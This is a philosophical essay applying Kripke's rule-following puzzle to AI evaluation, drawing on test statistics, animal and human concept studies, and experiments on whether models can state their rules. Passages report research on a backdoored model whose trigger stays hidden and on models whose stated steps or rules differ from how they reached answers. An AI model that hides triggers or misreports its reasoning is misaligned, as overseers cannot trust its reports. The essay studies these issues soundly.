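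The puzzle also applies to an adding machine, even though anyone can open it and look, because the machine has limits and can go wrong. To call one of its outputs a malfunction, we have to know which function it was supposed to compute, and Kripke argued that this depends on its designer's intentions. Some real machines behave rather like the sceptic's Maria. Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, report that Google's calculator gave 0 for 999,999,999,999,999 minus 999,999,999,999,998 because of the way it handles large numbers. The calculator is correct for almost all the subtractions people give it. We say that it subtracts with a flaw, and not that it perfectly computes some other function, because Google meant it to subtract.

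### Simplicity

Plus is simpler than quus, which needs a special clause for large numbers. But simplicity can help us discover which one Maria meant only if something about her made her mean one rather than the other. Scientists often choose between theories by their simplicity, but they also assume that there is something for the theories to be right or wrong about.

David Lewis gave simplicity a bigger role. He held that some properties are more *natural* than others, meaning that they correspond better to real similarities in the world, and that natural properties are easier to mean. Cases of adding are all alike in a way that cases of quadding are not, so, other things being equal, Maria meant addition. Naturalness could therefore settle what she meant, but it is unclear whether a notion that suits physical properties also suits mathematical functions. The main objection is that Maria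 knows what she means without first comparing how natural various functions are. Reiland thinks this objection works against Lewis's view as an account of what words mean, but not as an account of what thoughts represent.

Simplicity is more defensible as evidence of which rule a model is following. An evaluator can reasonably think that a model is more likely to be following the rule "remove threats" than the rule "remove threats until midnight on a certain date". But a rule that is simple for us may not be simple for a network, as the Othello network's many local rules suggest.

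### Community practice

Kripke's own answer was to stop looking for a fact about Maria and ask when people say that somebody means addition by "plus". They say this of Maria when her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially on easy sums, and when her mistakes look like failed attempts at the usual procedure. This practice is useful because a customer who wants five apples needs a grocer who adds as she does. On this view, we cannot say that Maria follows or breaks a rule if we consider her entirely on her own.

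*Asymmetric Communication* applies this answer to machines and argues that no fact about an isolated system determines which continuation is correct. The main objection is that a community, too, has only ever done finitely many sums, which is the same problem regularism ran into. Wright (1984) concluded that a community is no better a source of objective meaning than an isolated individual.

The sentence "Maria means addition" raises a related problem. Suppose our rule is to say it when her answers agree with ours. Our past use of the sentence also fits a rule of saying it until 2040 when her answers agree with ours, and after that when they disagree. To tell us which rule we are following, Kripke would need the kind of fact he has given up looking for.

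In *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-following*, Pettit uses shared practice in a more promising way. He thinks there really are rules and that practice explains how people come to follow them. People learn to respond to a pattern, identify it in joint activities, and teach it to their children. When two of them disagree about a case, they conclude that at least one of them has made a mistake. Pettit acknowledges the suspicion that this account presupposes rule-following at some point.

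Even if one of these accounts is right, we can use it only to determine which answers are correct, not how they were produced. If the community's practice makes 125 the right answer to 68 + 57, that answer is right whether someone carried a one or copied it from a neighbour.

### Primitive facts about meaning

Some philosophers reply that Maria meant addition and that nobody needs to explain this fact in other terms. Kripke called the reply desperate, because it leaves the state of meaning addition completely mysterious. He also found it hard to see how a finite state of mind could determine infinitely many answers. Colin McGinn and Boghossian think he dismissed the reply too quickly, because he never showed that facts about meaning must reduce to facts of another kind. McGinn notes that Kripke was happy to leave meaning unreduced in his other work.

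John McDowell and Barry Stroud go further and reject the sceptic's question. The sceptic assumes that whatever Maria has in mind must be interpreted before it can apply to a new sum. McDowell and Stroud hold that understanding "plus" is knowing how to apply it to new sums without interpreting anything. This agrees with Wittgenstein's remark that people follow rules blindly, and it seems to match how adding feels. But they still need to explain how a person's understanding guides her, which is what most critics ask for. An evaluator would also want a way to find out whether someone is in this primitive state, and the usual way is to look at how she uses the word.

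Hannah Ginsborg proposes a compromise. On her account, Maria is disposed to answer 125 and also takes this answer to be appropriate to what went before, without consulting a rule that makes it so. Taking the answer to be appropriate distinguishes Maria from a machine that just prints 125. Critics reply that Maria's past answers fit both plus and quus, even if each one seemed appropriate to her.

None of the four answers has won general agreement, but an evaluator can start work without choosing one. If dispositions settle what a model means, a test samples those dispositions, and if agreement with a community settles it, a test samples that agreement. If there is a primitive fact about what the model means, the model's responses are evidence of it. On any of these views, a finite test can support a conclusion about the rule without proving it.

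### A stated rule needs interpreting too

Stating the rule does not answer the sceptic, who can reinterpret the words used to state it. Maria could say that to add *x* and *y*, you count out *x* marbles, count out *y* more, push the two heaps together and count them all. But her past use of "count" is finite as well, and Kripke's sceptic suggests that by "count" she meant *quount*. To quount a heap is to count it in the usual way, unless someone formed it by joining two heaps and one of them had at least 57 marbles, in which case the answer is 5. If Maria then defines counting, the sceptic will reinterpret that definition too. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) quotes Wittgenstein's version of the point, that "every course of action can be made to accord with the rule".

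A model's statement of its rule therefore doesn't settle which rule it is following. Suppose the moderating model explains that it removes posts that convey an intention to harm someone. If its verdicts can't settle what it means by "threat", its explanations can't settle what it means by "harm" either.

A stated rule is still useful evidence. If the model also uses "harm" and "intention" as we do in thousands of other sentences, it is less likely to mean something strange by them. The evaluator can also test the stated rule on new cases. If the rule is to remove all posts that convey an intention to harm, the model should remove such posts in Spanish too, and the evaluator can check whether it does.

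### What 300 correct answers show

Evaluators face the ordinary problem of judging many cases from a few. They can say quite precisely how far a test supports a conclusion without having to refute someone who thinks that "count" might mean "quount".

Suppose an evaluator draws 300 posts at random from those that the site receives, and the model judges every one correctly. If the model's true error rate were 1%, it would have a 99% chance of judging each post correctly. Its chance of judging all 300 correctly would be

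0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049,

or about 4.9%. A model with a higher error rate would be even less likely to do so. The evaluator can therefore say, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%. The exact limit is the rate *p* for which (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, and this is 0.99%. A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of cases.

The 95% means that a model with an error rate above 1% would get a perfect score less than 5% of the time. The probability that this model's error rate is below 1% is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how likely a good model was before the test. The calculation also assumes that the posts are independent. If 200 of the 300 are copies of the same spam message, the test contains at most 101 different posts.

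Now suppose that the model follows the rival rule "remove threats unless they are in Welsh", and that one post in a thousand on this site is a threat in Welsh. The two rules differ on 0.1% of cases. The chance that a random test of 300 posts contains none of these cases is

0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.741,

so in about 74% of such tests the rival rule would go unnoticed. To have a 95% chance of including at least one Welsh threat, the evaluator would need about 3,000 posts. If the site receives 50,000 posts a day, the model will leave up about 50 threats daily while getting a perfect score on most tests of 300.

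Real models rarely get perfect scores, which makes the rival rule even harder to notice. If the model misjudges 2% of posts for various reasons, misjudging a single Welsh threat would be one of about seven errors, and the evaluator might assume it was another unrelated mistake.

An evaluator who thinks a model might miss threats in Welsh can find out by testing it on a few. Choosing cases this way takes far fewer tests than adding random ones, but it works only against rival rules that somebody has thought of. Since there are infinitely many possible rival rules, it makes sense to concentrate on those that the model's training makes likely. A model that saw little Welsh in training may well miss Welsh threats, but there is no reason to expect it to miss threats in posts of exactly 417 letters.

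The statistical conclusion also applies only to the kind of cases sampled. If Maria's teacher picks pairs of numbers at random from 0 to 99, about two thirds of the pairs will include a number of at least 57, and a few questions will be enough to distinguish plus from quus. If he picks only numbers below 57, even a million correct answers will not distinguish them.

Mathematicians make a related distinction between high confidence and proof. Tanswell and Berg give the example of the Miller–Rabin test, which can establish with arbitrarily high probability that a large number is prime but does not count as a proof. They argue that proofs written by language models could never give properly mathematical justification, however reliable the models became, because we could not trust the models to have settled on the same concepts as mathematicians. A human mathematician's record is finite too,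 so one may ask why we trust her to share those concepts. The best reply is that people go wrong in only a few systematic ways, which is also what justifies exams. Research could show how far this is true of models.

### Forming a general rule and reusing it

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) treat a model's training data as its history of use. They point out that passing a test on unfamiliar cases adds only finitely many cases to this history. They therefore tested whether ten models could state a general rule and apply it to new numbers.

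One experiment used 214 pairs of school word problems. In the first problem of one pair, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. In the second, a laboratory uses some of its ceramic blanks for testing and calibration and sells the rest. The story and the numbers change, but the calculation has the same form. In the direct condition, the model solved the second problem. In the other condition, it read the first problem with a key that named the quantities *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and had to write the general expression (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d*. The researchers then gave the model its own expression with the numbers from the second problem and asked for the result.

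Alibaba's Qwen3-32B solved 91.6% of the problems directly, and the smaller Qwen3-8B solved 90.2%. When they had to form and reuse an expression, their scores were 86.9% and 72.0%. The gap between them grew from 1.4 points to about 15, although the direct scores alone would suggest that the two models were about equally good.

The drop shows that the smaller model's score on solving the problems directly is a poor guide to whether it can state what it is doing and use that statement elsewhere. The model may still have had the rule when it solved the problems directly, because writing the expression also requires articulating the rule. Many people can work out what Janet earns but would struggle to put it into algebra.

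The published counts for Qwen3-32B also help to distinguish writing the wrong expression from misapplying the right one. The model wrote a correct expression for 191 of the 214 problems and answered 181 of those correctly. Judging by its overall score, it failed on 28 problems. It misapplied a correct expression in 10 of these and wrote a wrong expression in the other 18. In another version of the experiment, where the largest number in each new problem had 13 digits, the model's score fell to 43.5%, or 121 failures. It had written the right expression in 101 of these.

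A control supports the view that most of this second drop came from the arithmetic. When Qwen3-32B received the same labelled numbers and solved the 13-digit problems without first writing an expression, it scored 45.3%, which was hardly any better. The researchers had switched off the mode in which Qwen3 models reason at length before answering, limited answers to 1,024 tokens, and accepted only exact results. Most people would do badly at such sums with so little room for working, but nobody would conclude that they didn't know what subtraction was.

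### Adding by a supplied method

In the other main experiment, Barman and colleagues put a rule for addition in the prompt. To add 95 and 17, the model adds the last digits, 5 and 7, writes 2 and carries 1. It then removes those digits and applies the same rule to the remaining 9 and 1. 9 + 1 + 1 is 11, so it writes another 1 and carries 1. Only the carried 1 is left, and it goes in front to make 112. The model had to record every step, including the remaining digits, the carry and the answer so far.

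On 100 sums with five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B gave 90 correct answers but executed the rule correctly in only 24 of them. For 55,900 + 40,560, it removed the digits properly but wrote 0 as the next digit of the answer every time. Its recorded steps lead to 100,000, yet it gave the correct answer, 96,460. Across sums of all lengths, it recorded the right carry in only 49.4% of steps, about what it would have scored by always writing the same carry. Barman and colleagues also write in an appendix that even a more lenient scoring method finds no correct execution. This is hard to reconcile with the figure of 24, so that number should be treated with some caution. The mismatch between steps and answers is much larger than that uncertainty, since only 28 of the model's 594 correct answers matched the result of its own recorded steps.

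The model does not seem to have been following the method with occasional slips, because it would then have got most carries right. But it evidently had some way of adding, since nobody gets 90 five-digit sums right by luck. It probably used a method of its own, like a pupil who fills the page with something resembling the teacher's new method but does the sum the old way. Barman and colleagues found that the model failed to follow the supplied rule, not that it had no rule for addition. Even the 24 good records don't prove that the model got those answers from its recorded steps.

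A geometry experiment gave a different result for the same model, Qwen3-32B. The researchers supplied a rule, such as one for deciding whether three points lie on a line, and asked for a calculation followed by yes or no. Qwen3-32B answered 62.0% of the questions correctly, and 61.6% correctly with a sound calculation. OLMo-2-32B answered 57.4% correctly, but only 17.6% with a sound calculation. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, since the correct answer was yes for half the questions. The two models had similar scores, but Qwen3-32B had nearly always applied the rule when it answered correctly, while OLMo-2-32B usually had not.

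### Missing rules and limited execution

How accuracy falls as the numbers get longer is also informative. A 35-digit problem takes seven times as many steps as a 5-digit one. If Qwen3-32B had the same small chance of error at each step, its accuracy would fall from 90% at 5 digits to 0.9⁷, or about 48%, at 35. It scored 39%. Llama-3.1-70B, an older model, scored 82% at 5 digits, so the same calculation predicts about 25% at 35, but it got none right. A constant error rate per step could explain most of Qwen's decline but not Llama's.

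Some of the models that the researchers themselves trained on addition look more like Maria as the sceptic describes her. After training on numbers of up to 30 digits, Lucie-7B got 98.6% of such sums right, but it scored only 13.6% with 31 or 32 digits and 2.29% with 33 or 34. Barman and colleagues point out that such a test checks two abilities at once, handling longer numerals and applying the procedure to them, so the low scores may not mean that the model had learned a rule for short numbers instead of the rule for addition.

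Another of their results suggests that what looked like a missing rule for addition was at least partly trouble lining up the digits. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, Qwen3-0.6B got no sums right beyond that length. The researchers trained it again with extra information about which column each digit belonged to, but nothing about carrying. It then solved 34.2% of sums with 23 or 24 digits, though it still failed on most of the longer sums.

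A model's accuracy can also depend heavily on whether it writes out its intermediate results. When Llama-3.1-8B had to carry out a numbered series of operations and give only the final number, it was right 27.5% of the time. When it was asked for the intermediate results as well, it was right 97.2% of the time. The prompt included the procedure in both conditions, so an evaluator who ran only the first would have badly underestimated the model's ability to apply a rule.

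Barman and colleagues conclude that models have not really mastered abstraction (forming general rules) or recursion (applying a rule repeatedly to its own results), but the evidence supports a narrower conclusion. Limited execution accounts for most of Qwen3-32B's failures with 13-digit numbers, while the carries it recorded show that it failed to adopt a rule it had been given. Both problems probably contribute to the collapse beyond trained lengths. The tests also do not refute Kripke's sceptic, who can reinterpret the minus sign in (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d* as easily as the word "plus". But a model that writes the right expression and applies it to new numbers has passed a test that many rival rules would fail, and an evaluator cannot expect more of any test.

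All ten models have publicly available weights, and none was among the strongest systems of 2026, so the percentages may not apply to those systems. The recursive experiment would be easy to repeat with a stronger model, or with Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode switched on. If the recorded carries became correct and the answers began to match them, the original failure was probably an error in execution. If the model still wrote a row of zeros and then the right sum, the evaluator would have good reason to think it was adding by some other method, and could look for sums that method gets wrong.

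## People and animals that apply concepts they cannot explain

People also get right answers by methods they cannot describe. Griffin notes in *Brandom and the brutes* that very experienced hunters are often "amazingly inarticulate" about what they are doing, and that being good at something is different from being good at giving reasons for it. Anyone who says a model lacks a concept because it cannot state its rule must either say the same of the hunters or explain why the hunters are different.

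### Sorting strings by an unknown grammar

In 1967 the American psychologist Arthur Reber tested whether people could learn rules without being told them. He used an artificial grammar, a set of rules for the order of letters in a string. A much simpler grammar than his might require a string to begin with T, continue with any number of Ps (or none), and end with TS. It would allow TTS, TPTS and TPPPTS but not TSPT. Participants first memorised some grammatical strings. Reber then told them that the strings had followed rules, but not what the rules were, and asked them to judge whether new strings followed the same rules. They were right about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but could not state the rules.

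Reber called this *implicit learning* and believed that his participants had unconsciously abstracted the structure of the grammar. If so, they had a general rule that they could apply to new cases but could not put into words. But they may have learned a simpler rule, such as accepting any string made up of familiar pairs of neighbouring letters. The pairs in TPTS are TP, PT and TS. Someone who followed this rule would usually be right, but would wrongly accept TPTPTS, which contains only those pairs but is forbidden by my simple grammar.

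*Synthetic Grammar Learning* (Perruchet and Pacteau, 1990) tested this explanation. People who had studied only a list of the letter pairs judged new strings as well as people who had studied whole strings. Participants did extremely badly, although still better than chance, on ungrammatical strings made of valid pairs in the wrong places. The pairs that participants consciously recognised were enough to account for their scores on the standard test. *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning* (Dienes, Broadbent and Berry, 1991) also found that people's judgments about isolated parts of strings could account for how they classified whole ones.

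Reber had further evidence from an experiment with Lewis, in which participants rearranged scrambled letters into grammatical strings. How often each letter pair appeared in their solutions correlated strongly with its frequency in the grammar as a whole (0.72) but hardly at all with its frequency in the strings they had studied (0.04). This suggested that they knew the grammar itself. But *A reinterpretation of some earlier evidence for abstractiveness of implicitly acquired knowledge* reports the same pattern in people who had studied only a list of letter pairs, which could not have taught them any higher-level rules, and attributes it to biases in the procedure.

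So Reber's participants probably knew less than he thought, and were conscious of more of what they knew. They still could not explain their judgements, because recognising the pair TP as familiar is easier than explaining how one uses familiar pairs to judge a string. Participants in these experiments usually cannot describe the rule they use, and many say they are guessing. But the experiments are a poor counterexample to the high standard, because the participants may never have had the concept they could not explain.

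Native speakers are a better example, since they judge their own language far more accurately. "Who do you want to pay?" can ask who should receive the money or who should hand it over. Most English speakers find that "Who do you wanna pay?" can only ask who should receive it, yet hardly any could say why. Linguists usually explain this by saying that when the question asks who should hand over the money, "who" belongs between "want" and "to", as "Dan" does in "you want Dan to pay", and this stops the two words from merging.

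Someone who thinks that having a concept requires being able to explain it can reply that the speakers have only tacit knowledge of this rule, since they use it for little except forming and understanding sentences. This reply does not work for the hunters, because a skilled hunter uses his knowledge of deer to follow tracks, choose where to wait and stop a novice from approaching with the wind at his back. It is hard to see what we gain from a definition of "concept" that excludes this knowledge because he explains it badly.

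### Sincere explanations that are false

Some people explain their choices fluently but wrongly. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When they gave their reasons, no one mentioned a pair's position, and nearly all denied that it could have affected their choice.

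People can also fail to notice that they have changed their minds. Bem and McConnell had participants write essays against their own views while believing they had a free choice. Afterwards, their opinions had moved substantially towards what they had written. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, the participants reported their new opinions as their old ones, although a control group remembered its earlier opinions accurately.

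Nisbett and Wilson proposed that when people are asked why they responded as they did, they work out what would plausibly have caused the response rather than observing what did. Their answer will be right if the real cause was both noticeable and plausible. A fluent answer is not evidence that they observed the cause. People who can instantly give their mother's maiden name usually have no idea how they remembered it, and say that it just came to them. They talk much more readily about why they like somebody, but on this account they cannot observe that process either.

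A person's explanation of a decision is evidence of its cause only if they would have been less likely to give that explanation had the cause been different. Suppose Priya removes a post and says she did so because it mentions a knife. If she would have said this about any post that mentioned a knife, whatever had influenced her, her explanation is almost no evidence of why she removed this one. A colleague who had only read the post could have given the same explanation.

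Critics complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and a reanalysis of a related experiment found that its participants did have some access to their own mental processes. Other psychologists defend what people report while thinking aloud, before they have had to reconstruct anything. Few people would think of the position of some stockings as a cause, so such cases cannot show how often ordinary explanations are wrong.

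Priya can also be wrong about what made her remove a post but right about what makes it a threat. Nisbett and Wilson's evidence is about causes, so it does not show that people are bad at stating what justifies applying a concept. It does mean that a person or an AI model can state those reasons well without accurately explaining what led to the verdict.

### Pigeons that recognise trees

Animals cannot state rules, so if having a concept requires explaining it, they are ruled out before anyone tests them. For *Natural Concepts in Pigeons* (1976), the American psychologist Richard Herrnstein and two colleagues trained pigeons to peck a key differently depending on whether a picture showed a tree. Other experiments used water and one particular person. Some of the tree pictures showed only part of a tree, or one in the distance, while the pictures without trees included near misses such as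 celery and a vine climbing a wall. The pigeons learned to sort the pictures and also sorted pictures they had never seen. Pigeons can memorise hundreds of pictures, so the new ones were needed to test whether they had learned more than the training examples.

Herrnstein and his colleagues argued that no simple visual feature distinguishes all the pictures with trees. They thought the pictures share what Wittgenstein called a family resemblance, meaning that different trees are alike in different ways. Allen and Hauser (1991), in *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals*, accepted that something inside the pigeons must represent what the pictures have in common, but denied that this had to be a concept. They pointed out that a person who knows nothing about cars could learn to pick distributors out of a heap of engine parts by their shape. She would need to know what a distributor does to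 identify one with a completely different shape, or to reject another part that merely looked like one.

One can distinguish recognising a tree from recognising something *as* a tree. Some ants can recognise a dead nestmate in the first, weaker sense, since they carry corpses out to a refuse pile. But they do not recognise the nestmate as dead, because they identify corpses by chemicals such as oleic acid and will carry off almost anything daubed with it, including a live ant.

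The pigeons did better than the ants, since no single cue would have been enough. But new photographs of trees look much like old ones, and the pigeons only had to peck, so Brandom could say of them what he says of his parrot. A pigeon may know much more about trees, such as which ones are good to roost in, but the experiment did not test whether it connected that knowledge with the pictures. Allen and Hauser claimed only that these results do not show that pigeons have concepts, not that pigeons lack them.

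### Noticing when the evidence misleads

Allen and Hauser argue that a creature with a concept such as death represents death separately from the signs it uses to recognise it, so it can change its mind about the signs. People once treated the absence of a pulse as proof of death. Since the invention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation they have treated it only as evidence, but they still mean the same thing by "dead".

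To test this, they proposed giving an animal a drug that made it look dead and watching how its companions reacted, both then and when it revived. The researchers would later drug the same animal again, and then a different one. If the companions reacted the same way every time, they would probably not be distinguishing death from its signs. If they became more doubtful that either animal was dead, but still reacted normally after seeing an animal killed, this would be strong evidence that they had a concept of death. If they became doubtful only about the first animal, they might have no general concept of death, or they might think that this animal was faking.

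Allen and Hauser presented this as a thought experiment and acknowledged its ethical problems. An evaluator can do something similar with a language model without those problems. She could tell the moderating model that members of a cooking forum sign off with a picture of a knife, and see whether it stops treating the picture as a sign of a threat but still removes real threats that include it.

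Allen later suggested looking for self-correction. On the proposal in Allen (1999), in *Animal Concepts Revisited*, we may reasonably credit an animal with the concept of a tree if:

- it systematically distinguishes some trees from some things that are not trees;
- it can detect some of its own mistakes in doing so; and
- it can learn from detecting those mistakes to distinguish trees better.

Allen argued that an animal can notice such a mistake only if it can compare what it perceives with some internal standard. He offered the conditions as good grounds for crediting an animal with a concept, not as a definition of having one. In the same way, a victim's blood on someone's socks is a good reason to suspect him of murder but is not part of what murder is. Parellada (2021), in *Conceptual Analysis and Empirical Observations of Animal Minds*, finds the comparison misleading because we already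 know what murder is, whereas Allen's conditions help to decide what we should count as an animal concept.

Parellada thinks vervet monkeys meet the conditions. They give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Young monkeys sometimes give the wrong call and improve with age, and adults gradually stop responding to an individual that keeps raising false alarms. But a young monkey could improve without noticing its mistakes, perhaps because the adults' reactions encouraged the right calls, as a trainer encourages a parrot's squawk. Allen himself said that nobody had thoroughly investigated whether animals detect and learn from their own errors.

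Other researchers have mixed easy and hard tests and let animals decline any of them. Some monkeys decline mainly the hard tests, but pigeons have not done so reliably. Declining a test is weaker evidence than correcting a mistake, since an animal could learn to avoid certain pictures without any idea that it might be wrong about them.

### Davidson's argument from mistakes to language

Davidson also thought that a thinker must be able to recognise mistakes, but he concluded that animals without language have no thoughts at all. He argued that any thinker must have beliefs, and that nobody can have a belief without understanding that beliefs may be false. If Priya is surprised to find no coin in her pocket, she realises that her earlier belief was false. Davidson held that she needs the concept of belief to realise this, and that she could have acquired that concept only by communicating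 with others in language.

The lecture summary *Donald Davidson* illustrates this last step with two monkeys that scream when they see a lion and respond to each other's screams. In poor light, one of them reacts to a lion as if it were a gazelle. The other sees both the lion and the wrong reaction, and so has an example of a mistake. A lone monkey might make the same mistake and suffer for it, but would have no way of thinking that it had been mistaken. This may show that a creature needs company to get the idea of a mistake, but it does not obviously show that the creature needs language, since the monkeys in the illustration communicate only by screaming.

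The philosopher Adina Roskies replies that the argument depends on what "the concept of belief" means. She finds it unsound on each interpretation she considers, and says that its premises are all true only if the meaning shifts between them, which makes the argument invalid. If the phrase means an explicit understanding of what beliefs are, the concept may require language, but a toddler can believe there is a biscuit in the tin without that understanding. If it means only the ability to notice that things are not as one took them to be, perhaps every believer needs it, but a dog that finds no cat in the tree might have it. Davidson would say that the dog is merely startled, but he would need another argument to show that.

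Having the concept of belief could also mean being able to tell what others believe. Vervets seem to be poor at this, since they go on giving alarm calls long after their companions have seen the predator and escaped. Parellada concludes that they probably have beliefs about predators but none about one another's beliefs. In *Animals, Thoughts and Concepts*, the philosopher Hans-Johann Glock also rejects the argument from the concept of belief, and holds that animals can have simple thoughts. But he thinks Davidson's other arguments, including one from the way beliefs depend on other beliefs, help to show how far thought requires language.

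Even if Davidson were right, his argument would not show that a thinker must be able to explain a concept to have it. His argument requires a thinker to be able to speak and to understand that beliefs can be false. Priya could do both without being able to define a threat, and the hunters could do both too.

### Where this leaves the three demands

Correct use is still a reasonable requirement if it allows for mistakes, as it must for young vervets and Burge's patient. But the ants, the pigeons and the people who studied letter pairs show why correct sorting is not enough.

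The demand for inferential mastery best explains what was missing in those cases. Meeting it does not require language either. If a monkey stopped treating stillness as proof of death after seeing a companion revive, it would have drawn an inference from what it saw. Nobody has shown that any animal can make most of the inferences people draw from a death, but an animal could still have a related, simpler concept, as Allen and Hauser allow.

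If we credit people with a concept only when they can explain it, we must deny concepts to a great many people who reason well with them. That is reason enough not to require an explanation, from people or from models. An evaluator can still treat explanations as evidence and weigh them differently from case to case. A hunter who explains well how to find deer has probably worked much of it out from experience. A language model has trained on countless explanations written by other people, so a good definition of a threat is much weaker evidence that it can recognise one.

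## AI models whose stated rules and actual behaviour differ

It is hard to check a person's explanation of the rule behind their judgement, because we rarely know what the rule is. With a language model, researchers can choose a rule, train the model until its answers fit it, and then ask the model what it is doing. Some models trained this way could not state the rule they were applying. Other experiments have found models that state a rule but do not follow it.

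### Sorting by a rule without stating it

*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) introduced ArticulateRules, an early test with 29 kinds of rule for sorting short strings, such as "contains the word 'paris'" or "contains a digit". The model reads some strings labelled True or False, then labels a new one. The researchers also altered strings in 15 ways to detect whether the model was using a similar but different rule. For example, they changed "paris" to "parisian", which a model would mislabel if it looked only for those five letters.

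Most of the work dates from before June 2023 and concerns GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. At first GPT-3 sorted strings well by only five kinds of rule. The researchers trained it further, kept the ten kinds of rule it then applied to ordinary strings without mistakes, and trained it again on altered strings. After this, it was at least 95% accurate on these ten kinds, for both ordinary and altered strings. But when they asked it to state the rule in its own words, it got none of 200 right. They used GPT-4 to mark the answers, and would have accepted an unexpected rule if it described how GPT-3 sorted.

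GPT-3's 200 attempts came from only ten kinds of rule, so they were not independent. If they had been, the calculation that turned 300 correct answers into a limit on an error rate would put GPT-3's success rate below 1.5%, but without independence that exact limit means little. Further training in explaining rules hardly helped. The researchers trained GPT-3 on correct explanations for nine kinds of rule and tested it on the tenth, leaving out a different kind each time. It still scored zero on seven of the ten and above 15% on only one. Choosing between a right and a wrong statement was easier, and after similar training GPT-3 beat guessing on nine kinds.

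GPT-3 sorted well, but it is less clear that it followed the intended rules. The researchers left one type of alteration out of its training and then tested it on that type. It scored above 90% on all ten kinds of rule when the unfamiliar alteration was inserted instructions, on six when it was extra spaces, and on only three when it was Markdown, the asterisks and other marks that writers use for formatting. GPT-3 may therefore have been following other rules that work less well when the formatting changes. Its explanations would still be wrong, because it did not state those rules either.

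GPT-3 had the concept of, for example, a string that starts with a given word by the narrow version of the low standard, but not by the standard of articulation. Its case differs from that of the hunter who cannot explain how he finds deer, because the hunter uses what he knows in many ways. GPT-3 had learned to answer True or False, and the experiment did not test whether it could use the rule for anything else. OpenAI had not trained this version to follow instructions, so it may have failed to state the rule partly because it had trouble with the question.

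GPT-4 did much better without any extra training. On the three kinds of rule it handled best, it labelled every ordinary string correctly and stated the rule correctly 72% of the time, compared with 7% for the original GPT-3 on its own best three. However, GPT-4 was shown 64 labelled strings. A person could work out the rule by reading them, without ever having sorted a string, so GPT-4's statement of the rule need not have come from whatever it used to sort. Sherburn and colleagues accept this. They call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes the model's behaviour over a wide range of cases, and a rule can do that without having produced the behaviour, as in Quine's example of the two grammars.

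### Describing behaviour learned in training

A test of whether a model can report on itself has to rule out the possibility that it is relying only on examples. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own responses to hypothetical prompts. These models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data did, which suggests that the data was not the only source of their predictions. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed to match.

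The result suggests that a model has some access to facts about itself that an outsider with the same records lacks. But someone can predict what they will do without knowing why they would do it. Priya, the human moderator, could predict whether she would remove a post by imagining reading it and noticing her reaction. A model might similarly predict its answer by partly working it out and then reporting on it.

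In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a behaviour but never on a description of it. Some models learned to always choose the riskier of two options, and others learned to choose the safer one. When asked about themselves with no examples in the prompt, the models trained to choose the riskier option described themselves as more willing to take risks than the others did. Another model, trained to write code with security flaws, described its code as insecure.

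The shoppers who chose stockings by their position would have given much the same reasons whatever had influenced them. These models' descriptions are better evidence because they depended on what the models had learned to do. But the descriptions were also rather general. A model could come to associate itself loosely with risk, and this could affect both its choices and its self-description even if it had no exact rule to report. Betley and colleagues found a limit of this kind with backdoors, which are behaviours that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in the prompt. Their models could sometimes identify that they had a backdoor, but could not by default state the trigger.

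Language models have been shown to be able to describe some of their broad tendencies, so GPT-3's failure does not show that language models in general cannot describe what they have learned. But describing a broad tendency is much less than stating the rule behind a particular verdict. For example, a moderation model could correctly report that it is strict about threats without explaining how it decides what counts as a threat.

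### Right answers from unintended rules

A model's explanation can be useful because it reveals the wrong rule. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to solve grid puzzles and state the rule for each puzzle. The puzzles came from ConceptARC, a set of 480 covering sixteen concepts. In the main experiment, each model could write and run short programs and received the grids as rows of digits, with one digit for each colour.

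The researchers sorted the stated rules into three classes. A rule was *correct-intended* if it captured the idea behind the puzzle, *correct-unintended* if it fitted the examples in some other way, and *incorrect* if it did not fit them. In one puzzle, Claude stated the intended rule, which was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed ranking the objects by size, breaking ties by the arbitrary digit that stood for each object's colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. o3 proposed removing all the smallest objects, which did not fit the examples.

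Gemini's rule is an ordinary rival rule, but Gemini stated it openly, so nobody had to guess at it and design a case to expose it. The table shows how many test grids each model got right when given the puzzles as digits, and how those correct grids divide by the rule given with each. The people saw the puzzles as pictures.

| | Grids correct | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Could not be classified |
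|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

More than a quarter of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. o3 scored slightly higher than the people did, so scores alone would not have revealed this difference.

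The comparison with people is less certain than it looks. For nearly a fifth of people's correct answers, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of these rules had been unintended or incorrect, people's share would have been 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be much smaller than the reported one. The study that supplied the human data also collected no rules from people who got the grid wrong. Its participants saw colours, so they could not have used shortcuts based on digits. Beger and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether people would use such shortcuts if they saw the digits.

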